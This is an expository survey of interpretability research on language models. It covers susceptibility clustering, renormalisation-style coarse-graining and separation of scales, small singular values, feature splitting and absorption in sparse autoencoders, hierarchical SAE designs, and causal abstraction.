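None of the functions of two inputs identifies which part of the network makes the inputs similar. Susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Structural Inference* (2025), connect an input to a component. The calculation again samples weights near the trained ones:

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

Here φ_C is a quantity tied to component C, such as an attention head, ℓ is the loss on one token in context, and L is the average loss. The susceptibility estimates how the component would respond if the token in that context became slightly more common in the training data. Computing one susceptibility for each attention head gives a vector for every token in context.

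These vectors form a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into pairs, each with a pattern over tokens and a pattern over heads. As Gordon and colleagues describe the 2025 result, the decomposition linked repeated sequences in the text to the *induction circuit* of an attention-only transformer with 3 million weights. The heads in this circuit find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Kernel eigenmodes had given patterns over inputs without locating them in the network, so this link to circuits is useful, though it depends on choosing heads as the components.

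In 2026, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They found 510 clusters, had a language model label them, and reviewed the labels by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

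The clusters often reflect how a token is used. An asterisk for multiplication and one for formatting fall into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" after a subject fall into the same one. This improves on gradient clusters that mostly group predictions of the same token, although many of the 510 clusters still contain only one predicted token.

To explain the clusters, the researchers apply a singular value decomposition to the probabilities of the next token given the context. The resulting *modes* are patterns in which tokens follow which contexts. A token's susceptibility vector is a sum over pairs of modes, where each term multiplies a number that depends only on the data by a vector that describes the model's response. A cluster should form where many tokens share a strong mode and the model responds to it. Nobody can compute the modes for real text, because the true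 probabilities are unknown.

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with sparse autoencoders, which Lin had not done for the eNTK. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters, meaning that some autoencoder feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters' tokens. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller model, so a missing match could be due to the difference in model or in method. An autoencoder can assign several features to one token, while the clustering puts each token in at most one cluster.

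The tokens in the Pythia-14M clusters remained clustered when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random groups of tokens did not. But when the researchers searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which may make the clusters less distinct.

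## What coarse-graining requires of a unit

The methods described so far can produce lists of thousands of units. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out most of them, so an analyst needs to know which units to drop and how much the dropped units could still affect the model's behaviour. Physicists face the same problem with materials and handle it with *renormalisation*, which Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt to neural networks.

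### Blocks of coin flips and blocks of spins

Renormalisation repeats two steps. We drop the finest variables, then rescale the rest so we can compare the new description with the old one. After several rounds, some quantities have grown and others have almost vanished.

A long row of independent coin flips illustrates this. Let heads count as 1 and tails as −1, with a slight bias that makes the mean 0.01. In each round, we group the variables into pairs, keep each pair's sum, drop its difference, and divide the sum by √2 to keep the variance at about 1. This multiplies the mean by √2 and halves the excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the variable after standardizing it to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3, the value for a normal distribution. After ten rounds, each variable stands for 1,024 flips, the mean has grown from 0.01 to 0.32, and the excess kurtosis has gone from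 −2 to −0.002. From these variables alone, it is easy to detect the bias but hard to tell that the data came from coins.

Physicists call a quantity *relevant* if it grows in this way and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the general rule that rescaling lengths by a factor b multiplies a small disturbance by b^y, so it is relevant if y is positive and irrelevant if y is negative. Here b is 2, and y is ½ for the mean and −1 for the excess kurtosis. A *fixed point* is a description that further rounds leave unchanged. For an unbiased coin, the rounds lead to the normal distribution, which is a fixed point.

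The Ising model represents the atoms in a magnet as a lattice of spins, each +1 or −1, that tend to match their neighbours. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff divided the lattice into small blocks and gave each block a single effective spin, such as the value that most of its spins have. Near the temperature at which the magnet loses its order, differences in temperature and external field grow with repeated blocking, while the effects of details such as the lattice's geometry shrink. This is why magnets and alloys with different microscopic structures can behave identically on large scales near such a transition.

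### Ordering variables by variance

To form blocks, we have to know which variables are neighbours. In *PCA meets RG*, Bradde and Bialek (2016) use variance instead of distance to decide what to drop. On a regular lattice, the principal components are waves, and shorter waves typically have less variance, so dropping the shortest waves means dropping the components with the least variance. We can also rank components by variance when there is no lattice. Bradde and Bialek drop the low-variance components, rescale the variables to keep their average variance fixed, and check whether the distribution moves towards a normal one or away from it.

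They begin with variables φᵢ that are nearly normal:

log P = −½ Σ Kᵢⱼφᵢφⱼ − (g/24) Σ φᵢ⁴ + constant

The number g measures the departure from a normal distribution. If g is zero, K is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the components with the least variance have the largest eigenvalues λ of K. Suppose the density of the eigenvalues of K is proportional to λ^(α−1). To a first approximation, halving the largest λ that we keep multiplies g by 2^(2−α). On a lattice in D dimensions, α is D/2, so each halving multiplies g by 1.41 in three dimensions and by 0.71 in five. Bradde and Bialek thus recover the known result that the g term is relevant below four dimensions, meaning that g grows with each halving.

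In this calculation, variance determines the order in which components are dropped, but "relevant" describes g, a property of the distribution of the remaining components, so high variance doesn't make a component relevant. *Coarse–graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) similarly describes the coarse-graining step as essentially PCA, but renormalisation as a search for simplicity "in the space of models". An analyst who only truncates a spectrum has therefore done PCA without renormalisation.

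Bradde and Bialek also applied their procedure to recordings of 160 neurons in a retina responding to films. They combined eight successive 20-millisecond intervals to get 1,280 variables. The eigenvalues fell smoothly, without a gap that could justify a cutoff. As they dropped components, the typical fourth moment settled well above 3, the value for a normal distribution, so the activity did not become normally distributed as averages of independent coin flips do. *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025) describes a current version of this test, which repeatedly halves the number of components.

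Other definitions of relevance depend on what we can still learn from coarse data. Bény's *Inferring relevant features* (2018) describes relevant features as the changes to a system that remain easiest to distinguish after coarse-graining. According to Nemenman's *Renormalizing complex models*, Machta and colleagues (2013) call a parameter relevant if we can infer it from coarse-grained data. The coin's bias is relevant in both senses. But neither definition refers to an output that depends on the variables, and in a network we usually want to explain the output.

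### What a scheme takes in and gives back

Greenspan and colleagues do include the output. They list three inputs and three outputs for any coarse-graining scheme, shown here with illustrative examples:

| Part of the scheme | In a magnet | In a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input: features | single spins | modes of a layer's kernel |
| Input: a scale and a cutoff | distance, up to the size of a block | eigenvalue, down to that of the 50th mode |
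| Input: observables and an error budget | magnetisation, to within 1% | probability of the right answer, to within 0.01 |
| Output: a smaller set of features | block spins | the top 50 modes |
| Output: an ordering by relevance | temperature before lattice geometry | modes ordered by their effect on that probability |
| Output: a bound on the influence of the rest | the most that details inside blocks can change the magnetisation | the most that the other modes can change that probability |

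The property they most want from a scheme is *separation of scales*. Given the coarse description, disturbances confined to the irrelevant variables must not change an observable X by more than ε. To make this testable, we also have to specify a set of inputs and a maximum size r for the disturbance δ. If h stands for the activations on an input, the claim is

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

for every input in the set and every δ in the dropped variables with a length of at most r. For example, an analyst might claim that on 10,000 given prompts, no change of length 5 or less in the dropped directions of layer 12 alters the probability of a refusal by more than 0.01. A single counterexample refutes this.

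The coarse variables should also screen off the fine ones. Once we know a block's spin, learning the individual spins inside it should add almost nothing to our predictions about distant blocks. Greenspan and colleagues call this *hierarchical conditional independence* and treat it as the reason we can safely ignore fine detail.

A coarse-graining scheme takes units ordered by scale and reorders them by relevance. Greenspan and colleagues' first approximation ranks kernel modes by eigenvalue, using the eigenvalue to measure both scale and relevance. The observable then has no effect on the ranking, although their glossary defines relevant features as those whose disturbance significantly changes the chosen observables.

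### A variable with little variance and a large effect

The two orderings can be exact opposites. In the four-input example from the discussion of kernels, the activation kernel has eigenvalue 16 for the first axis and 4 for the second. Suppose the next layer reads these activations with the weights (0.1, 3), so that the output is 0.1h₁ + 3h₂:

| Activations | Full output | Without the second axis | Without the first axis |
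| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | −2.8 | 0.2 | −3 |
| (−2, 1) | 2.8 | −0.2 | 3 |
| (−2, −1) | −3.2 | −0.2 | −3 |

Dropping the second axis keeps 80% of the variance, but it shifts every output by 3 and gives two of the four outputs the wrong sign. Dropping the first axis keeps only 20% of the variance but shifts every output by just 0.2. If the outputs may shift by at most 0.5, only the first axis can be dropped. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the square of its readout weight gives 0.16 for the first axis and 36 for the second, which correctly ranks the axes by their effect on the outputs.

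Ranking axes by variance is correct for a different observable, the activations themselves. The first axis reconstructs them with the smallest squared error possible for a single axis.

The eNTK ranks the axes in the same misleading order, even though it uses the output's gradients. Suppose the activations come from a first layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so they equal the inputs. For two inputs with activations h and h′, the readout weights contribute h·h′ to the kernel, and the first-layer weights contribute (0.1² + 3²) h·h′. The total is 10.01 h·h′, which gives eigenvalues of 160.16 and 40.04. The values of the readout weights enter the kernel only through the sum of their squares, which is the same whichever axis has the large weight.

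We can also split each unit's scale evenly between the two layers without changing the function. The incoming and outgoing weights are then both 0.32 for the first unit and both 1.73 for the second.

| | First axis | Second axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation kernel, original weights | 16 | 4 |
| eNTK, original weights | 160.16 | 40.04 |
| Activation kernel, balanced weights | 1.6 | 12 |
| eNTK, balanced weights | 51.2 | 24.4 |
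| Shift in the output if we drop the axis, either version | 0.2 | 3 |

The activation kernel now has the right order, but the eNTK still doesn't, because much of it comes from the inner products of the raw inputs.

Greenspan and colleagues anticipate failures like this. They note that a scheme may order variables along the wrong scale, place its cutoff badly, or use a notion of relevance that doesn't match the detail a computation needs. They also describe *dangerously irrelevant* features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still have a definite effect on large-scale behaviour. The second axis above loosely fits that description, but a better ranking solves the problem there, whereas in physics the term refers to a harder case.

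The standard example is g, the strength of the fourth-power term, in more than four dimensions. In the simplest theory of a magnet slightly below its critical temperature, the magnetisation m minimises −½tm² + gm⁴/24, where t measures the distance below that temperature, so m = √(6t/g). For t = 0.01, m is 0.24 if g is 1, and 2.4 if g is 0.01. Each round of coarse-graining makes g smaller, but setting g to zero removes the minimum and makes the predicted magnetisation infinite. A network could have a similar problem wherever it divides by a small quantity, as can happen in normalisation layers.

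### Small singular values in transformers

Real language models also contain small quantities that matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studied the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. A singular value is the factor by which a weight matrix stretches activations along a particular direction. One way to compress a model is to set the smallest singular values to zero.

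In a large matrix of independent random numbers, the singular values fall within a predictable range. If the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, the largest is about three times the smallest. Staats and colleagues took values outside this range as signs of learning. They found such values at both ends of the spectrum of one of BERT's MLP matrices, and compared the corresponding singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. The inner product with the best-matching eigenvector exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. For a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.1.

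Pythia's MLP matrices showed the same pattern, but its attention output matrices stayed within the random range. The directions with large singular values already matched the activations after 1,000 training updates, while those with the smallest values developed a strong match only late in training.

Staats and colleagues report that removing small singular values worsens a model's predictions of text. One earlier study had found these values essential, while another had found that removing them could help. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The small values may look unimportant before fine-tuning, but removing them after fine-tuning significantly harms performance. They suggest that compressing a model in this way after alignment training could undo some of that training. If so, the loss on ordinary text would be a poor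 observable for checking the compression.

A singular value doesn't reflect the size of the activations, just as the variance in the readout example doesn't reflect the weights. A singular value of 0.1 has as much effect where the activations reach 20 as a singular value of 2 has where they reach 1. These results therefore don't mean that small singular values matter more than large ones. The overlap score doesn't show which case applies, because it counts a match with any eigenvector, whatever its eigenvalue. To find out how much a direction matters, an analyst still has to remove it and measure the output.

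### No given distance, and perhaps no fixed point

In a simple magnet, each spin interacts directly only with nearby spins, which greatly limits the interactions that a theory has to include. Nemenman considers it harder to find such limits in complex data than to carry out the coarse-graining. There are about 2^N possible interactions among N variables, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Beyond the pairwise terms, Bradde and Bialek's model includes only the fourth power of each variable, which adds N terms. It leaves out products of four different variables, and there are about 41 billion of these for 1,000 variables. Nemenman warns that many tiny interactions of this sort could add up to a large effect, so the covariance spectrum alone may not determine what is relevant.

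Researchers can construct a substitute for distance. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) groups the neurons whose activities are most strongly correlated, wherever they are. Greenspan and colleagues suggest using the distance between tokens in a text or the similarity of inputs under a kernel. They acknowledge that a bad choice could produce a cryptic description in which everything interacts with everything else. Even in physics, naively removing spins from a two-dimensional Ising model gives an exact description with long-range interactions, and cutting those interactions by hand makes the description inexact. Greenspan and colleagues propose testing candidates on artificial data with a known hierarchy.

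A reader raised a related objection to *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post by two of the agenda's authors. Methods from physics seem to assume many similar parts, but a trained network may be more like an animal. The reader asked whether these methods, given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger in shuffled order, could find its cells and tissues or only its overall thermodynamics. The authors replied that they don't want to assume uniformity. Physicists who study impurities in a regular crystal can describe the nearest few individually and treat distant ones as noise. One of the authors hopes to similarly describe a few of a network's circuits in detail and the rest statistically.

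Marks and colleagues' circuits already have roughly this form, with some named features and large error nodes. The author suggests that researchers should at least model these errors as nearly normal noise instead of only reporting their size. This would be a useful test because errors that don't look like noise probably contain structure that is missing from the explanation.

Greenspan and colleagues also concede that networks may have no fixed points other than trivial ones. Coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they stop at the scale at which one measures the observable. This is a good answer for the separation-of-scales inequality, which doesn't involve fixed points. However, a fixed point also gives physicists a reason to expect small effects to stay small in systems that nobody has examined. Without one, an analyst has evidence only about the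 inputs and disturbances that somebody has tried.

### Average bounds and worst cases

This limitation is serious because the title of Greenspan and colleagues' paper refers to worst-case guarantees. They say they can reasonably expect a probabilistic bound, though ideally they would like a strict one.

Suppose a dropped variable is 10 on one input out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest, and the output is a sum that includes it. Dropping it causes an average squared error of only 0.01, but makes the output wrong by 10 on that one input. A small average error can therefore hide a large error on an input where the model does something dangerous.

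Searching for harmful disturbances is a stronger test, but its result depends on how long the search runs, as it did for Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. A proof would cover every disturbance, but simple proofs give very loose bounds for deep networks. For example, if each of 20 layers can at most double a disturbance, multiplying these factors bounds its final size at about a million times the original.

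Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales only in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they accept that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings. They argue that even a conjectural bound would help to limit how much dangerous behaviour could hide in small-scale details. That depends on how the bound is derived, because one based on typical inputs gives little information about behaviour that is rare by design.

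### When a coarse variable is warranted

Freeborn proposes a criterion for treating a variable found by machine learning as part of a system's physics and not just as a useful predictor. The variable's relationship to the behaviour it explains must hold under every change that is irrelevant according to the theory of that system. Scientists have to specify those changes independently of the tests the variable has passed, because otherwise they could dismiss every failure as a case the variable was never meant to cover.

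He compares two examples. In 2018, Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a network to compress a block of Ising spins into one variable while keeping as much information as possible about distant spins. The network learned the majority rule, which was already known. Applying the learned rule repeatedly gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for a quantity whose exact value is 1. Freeborn considers this variable warranted, whether or not anyone recognises the majority rule, because established theory specifies which changes to the magnet shouldn't matter, and a separate result shows that this kind of training favours the patterns whose correlations fade most slowly with distance.

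The second example is *softness*, a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings in a liquid that is turning into glass. In simulations, about 90% of the particles that were about to move had positive softness. But physicists don't agree on a theory that specifies the materials and conditions in which this relationship should hold. Freeborn therefore considers softness unwarranted for now, though he stresses that this doesn't show that it is merely a proxy. He also cites a 2024 test by Swain, Ridout and Nemenman in which the same procedure predicted well from realistic amounts of data but systematically underestimated the energy barrier it was supposed to measure.

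Freeborn's examples come from physics, but a direction from a sparse autoencoder is in much the same position as softness. Researchers can compute the direction exactly and often predict behaviour with it, but they have no theory of which changes it should survive. Where no fixed point is available, Freeborn recommends that scientists first use a theory to classify a change as irrelevant, then derive a prediction from that classification, and only then run the test.

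We know in advance that some changes to a network are irrelevant, such as rescaling a ReLU unit. Rescaling can reverse a ranking by eigenvalue, so such a ranking fails this test. It is harder to say whether a feature should survive a new wording of the prompt or a new random seed for training. The answer depends on the behaviour the feature is supposed to explain, and the analyst has to decide it before running the test.

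## Coarse-graining directions and circuits

A coarse-graining scheme needs a scale along which to merge or drop variables. The obvious scale for directions is the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and for circuits it is the size of the nodes. Because the analyst chooses both, the claim that a smaller dictionary describes the same network more coarsely needs evidence.

### One letter, two directions

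In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. They worked mostly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and with publicly available SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 dictionary entries. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations to establish what a direction for that letter should detect.

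In one dictionary, two entries matched the probe for "L", one active on words that start with a lowercase l and the other on words that start with a capital L. A classifier using both entries recognised the letter clearly better than one using only a single entry. This is an example of *feature splitting*, in which several narrow entries replace one broad entry, usually as the dictionary grows.

We can still coarse-grain when a feature splits like this, by treating "starts with L" as active whenever either entry is active. We lose only the distinction between capital and lowercase letters.

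### When a general direction goes silent

Another of these dictionaries has an entry that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe for S classifies it correctly. Instead, an entry for the word "short" is active. This entry's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main entry's, but its coefficient is about five times as large, so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the activations as the main entry does on other words.

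Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" entry affected the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other entry. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. The model therefore used the general feature on this word, even though the SAE's general entry did not activate. They call this *feature absorption*.

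The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", orthogonal and of length 1. The word "short" has the activation f₁ + f₂, and other words that start with S have f₁. A faithful dictionary contains f₁ and f₂ and uses both on "short", while an absorbing dictionary contains f₁ and f₁ + f₂ and uses only f₁ + f₂ on "short". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the absorbing dictionary uses fewer directions on "short".

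In the researchers' toy example, f₁ is present in 25% of inputs and f₂ in 5%, always together with f₁. The average sum of coefficients is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 for the faithful dictionary and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the absorbing one. In their proof, the absorbing direction can be longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length of each direction at 1, which raises the coefficient on "short" from 1 to √2, but the sum is still 0.27, so the penalty favours the absorbing dictionary either way.

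Absorption also occurs when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a variant where this happened 5% of the time, the general entry's coefficient fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested on a language model showed some absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general entry is completely inactive and a single other entry replaces it.

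Feature absorption is a worse problem for coarse-graining than feature splitting is, because an analyst who drops the feature for "short" as an unimportant detail also drops the information that the word starts with S.

Too strong a penalty can have the opposite effect and merge specific features into a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this pays. Suppose k related features are active at once, and each is a shared direction plus a distinct part of squared length α². Coding them separately costs kλ, where λ is the penalty per active entry. Using only the shared direction costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper if

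λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active features and 0.28 with ten. Zhang found the predicted pattern in SAEs for Pythia-160m, using families of related words such as fruits. So the same feature can be broad, narrow or partly missing, depending on a penalty the analyst sets.

### Two tests for a smallest unit

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary contains the network's basic features. The paper calls a set of features *canonical* if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones).

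To test completeness, they moved entries between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call *stitching*. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. If adding an entry from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the entry carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already has overlapping entries, which the new entry should replace. They could usually predict the result from cosine similarity. Entries with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error.

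Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new by this standard. Adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of the new entries responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 where this entry was active and by 0.48 elsewhere. When Leask and colleagues matched two SAEs of the same size, 94% of entries had a counterpart, so a different random seed can't explain most of the new entries.

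Each doubling from 768 to 12,288 entries added some that captured features the smaller dictionaries had missed, so none of the smaller dictionaries was complete. But the larger dictionaries also contained entries that each resembled several entries in a smaller one. For example, a small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, whereas a larger one might have nine for combinations such as "blue square". The larger dictionary then uses one active entry per object instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

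To test whether dictionary entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four at a time. It rebuilt the direction for Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The capital-E direction is what we would expect from absorption.

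The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Four entries from a random dictionary of this size would explain less than 10% of a random direction, so the decoder directions do share structure. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries.

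Together, the tests are evidence against a smallest unit. A larger dictionary both adds missing features and combines existing ones, so no single size is both complete and atomic. The evidence about any particular entry is weaker, since 45% of the variance remains unexplained and some of it could be a component specific to Einstein. The study covered only two language models.

### The case for atomic features

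Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a smallest unit exists. They assume that every activation vector is a non-negative combination of at most K directions from a fixed list. They prove that this list is essentially unique if every combination of K features occurs in the data in sufficiently varied strengths. A different list that still reconstructs every activation vector exactly can't use fewer active directions per input, and a shorter list would need at least twice as many active directions on some inputs.

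The condition on combinations is strong, and both problems above violate it. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", and no shape is both a square and a circle. This is why an absorbing dictionary, or one with an entry for "blue square", can be sparser than the true list with no reconstruction error.

A further theorem allows for hierarchies of features. It implies that, if the SAE's sparsity suits the data, larger SAEs recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, and a sufficiently large SAE contains both general and specific features. A general feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should therefore reappear when the dictionary grows further.

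Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE. On three hierarchies, including places and biological species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features did weaken at medium sizes and then return.

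These results don't directly contradict those of Leask and colleagues, who studied a different kind of representation and did not adjust the sparsity in the same way. But these results suggest that some splitting disappears once dictionaries are large enough. The remaining 30% of features, which lacked a match in at least one larger SAE, are harder to explain. Under the theory, they would be mixtures of atomic features, but they could also be evidence that no list of atomic features exists.

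### Dictionaries with several levels

If general features disappear because the sparsity penalty favours specific ones, changing the training objective should help. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the dictionary and require its first entries to work on their own. With ĥₘ for the reconstruction from the first m entries, the loss is

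L = ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖²

plus a small term that keeps entries from going unused. There are five nested dictionaries in all.

The two-feature example shows why this prevents absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the entry for "starts with S". On the input "short", its squared error is 1 if that entry is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Since "short" makes up 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss, while the smaller sum of coefficients subtracts 0.05 times the sparsity penalty. That penalty was 0.00003 in the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, so absorption would no longer lower the total loss.

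On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with a standard design, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active entries instead of the number per token. Both had about 40 active entries per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per letter | about 3 | about 1 |
| Variance rebuilt | 72% | 70% |

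In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55% of the variance of the standard SAE's, so the Matryoshka directions overlapped less. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. On models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, they did no better than other SAEs, and somewhat worse when many directions were active. This result doesn't count heavily against the method, because the squares on a board form no obvious hierarchy.

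*Matching pursuit* SAEs, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), change the encoder instead. The encoder picks the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the activations, subtracts that component, and repeats the search on the remainder. Suppose the dictionary contains a general direction (1, 0, 0) and two specific ones, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). On the activations (2, 1, 0), the three inner products are 2, 1 and 0.6, so a simple linear encoder finds all three features. Matching pursuit subtracts the component along the general direction, then the component along (0, 1, 0). Nothing remains, so it never selects the third direction. Decoding the "onion" codes of small recurrent networks also works by subtracting one value before reading the next.

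The paper tested the method on 20 synthetic features, nine of them children of three general ones. The standard SAEs absorbed the general features. The Matryoshka SAE kept them, but it gave the specific features of one family directions that pointed partly away from each other. This is probably because a general entry that has to reconstruct inputs without its children's entries drifts towards the average of its children, and their entries then correct for the drift. Matching pursuit recovered both levels unless the specific features overlapped strongly. However, its greedy choices may not be the best overall, and it picks the strongest component first, which isn't always the most general one.

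Newer designs build a tree into the dictionary. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), each general entry has its own small dictionary, which the SAE uses only when the general entry is active. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions another design that jointly learns the entries and the links between general and specific ones.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* why it is unreliable to infer such links only from which entries are active together. One of their entries responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test, an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" was its child, because the time entry was also very weakly active whenever the political one was. Another entry had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, and many specific entries passed as its children.

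The additional test uses a probe trained to predict where the child entry is active, and requires the parent and child directions to both have a large inner product with the probe's direction. The political entry failed because the time direction was nearly orthogonal to its probe's direction. The resulting SAE found more coherent pairs than earlier designs. But the probe is trained on the child entry's own activity, so the test checks whether the two entries are consistent with each other, not whether the network represents one concept as a case of the other.

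### Whether the order belongs to the model

A tree-shaped SAE is designed so that a child can be active only when its parent is. The hierarchy in a Matryoshka SAE also depends on the training objective. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, absorption rose. With ten nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved less of the model's performance. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

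The evidence for individual features is stronger than the evidence for their order. Removing the S component from "short" changed the model's spelling, and this evidence about the model doesn't depend on where an SAE places the feature. Some features also persist when the SAE's training text changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of features matched between any two, compared with at most 15% for principal components. According to their theory, however, the order in which features appear depends on how common they are in the training text.

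One could test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only that text. If the text is mostly about chemistry and entries for individual chemical elements appear before a general entry for science, dictionary size measures frequency rather than generality.

A stronger experiment would vary the model by training one language model on each of two artificial texts with identical word frequencies. In the first text, the words of a group would appear in similar contexts, and in the second, each word would have its own random contexts. If the groups appeared in a nested SAE's features for both models, the SAE would be producing them itself. If they appeared only for the first model, researchers could replace a word's group component with that of another group and check whether the model's predictions change to match the new group. They could also save the first model at several points in training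 to see whether it learns the groups before the individual words, since that order would come from the model's training and not from the SAE's.

### Larger nodes in a circuit

The smallest nodes in a circuit are usually neurons or learned features. Attention heads and MLPs are larger, and an analyst can also group nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one mechanism can span several heads, so these units don't always fit inside one another.

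*Causal abstraction* provides a criterion for when a coarser description is correct. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The coarse model is an algorithm with a few named variables, each corresponding to part of the network. It is correct if changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To test this, researchers replace the activations of the corresponding part with those from another input and compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

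Suppose a network adds three positive numbers a, b and c. One unit computes u = a + b, another computes v = c, and the output is u + v. There are two candidate algorithms, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), and both always give the right answer. Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7):

| Change | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm (a + b) + c, with a + b taken from the second input | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Algorithm a + (b + c), with b + c taken from the second input | 1 + 12 = 13 |
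| Network, with u taken from the second input | 12 |
| Network, with v taken from the second input | 10 |
| Network, with both taken from the second input | 16 |

The network matches (a + b) + c if u stands for the intermediate sum. No replacement gives 13, so neither unit alone nor the two together can stand for b + c.

Now suppose a and b have separate units, and the next layer adds their values. We can merge these units into one node with the value a + b. If we raise one unit by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5, the merged node and the output both stay the same, so the merged description loses nothing that affects the output. If the next layer gave the units weights of 1 and 2, the same changes would shift the output by 0.5, and the right coarse variable would be a + 2b.

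### Maps that do too much

In real networks, a variable rarely corresponds to just a few units, so Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* (2023), which searches for a rotation of the activations that aligns the variable with a few coordinates. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". Their non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy, although the models couldn't do the task.

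For example, suppose a layer gives four inputs the activations 0.3, 0.9, 1.7 and 2.2. Because the numbers differ, a map can use a lookup table to translate them into any variable that an algorithm computes from the input. To change the variable, the map replaces the activation with a value that makes the later layers produce the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then matches the network perfectly, even though the lookup table is what computes the variable.

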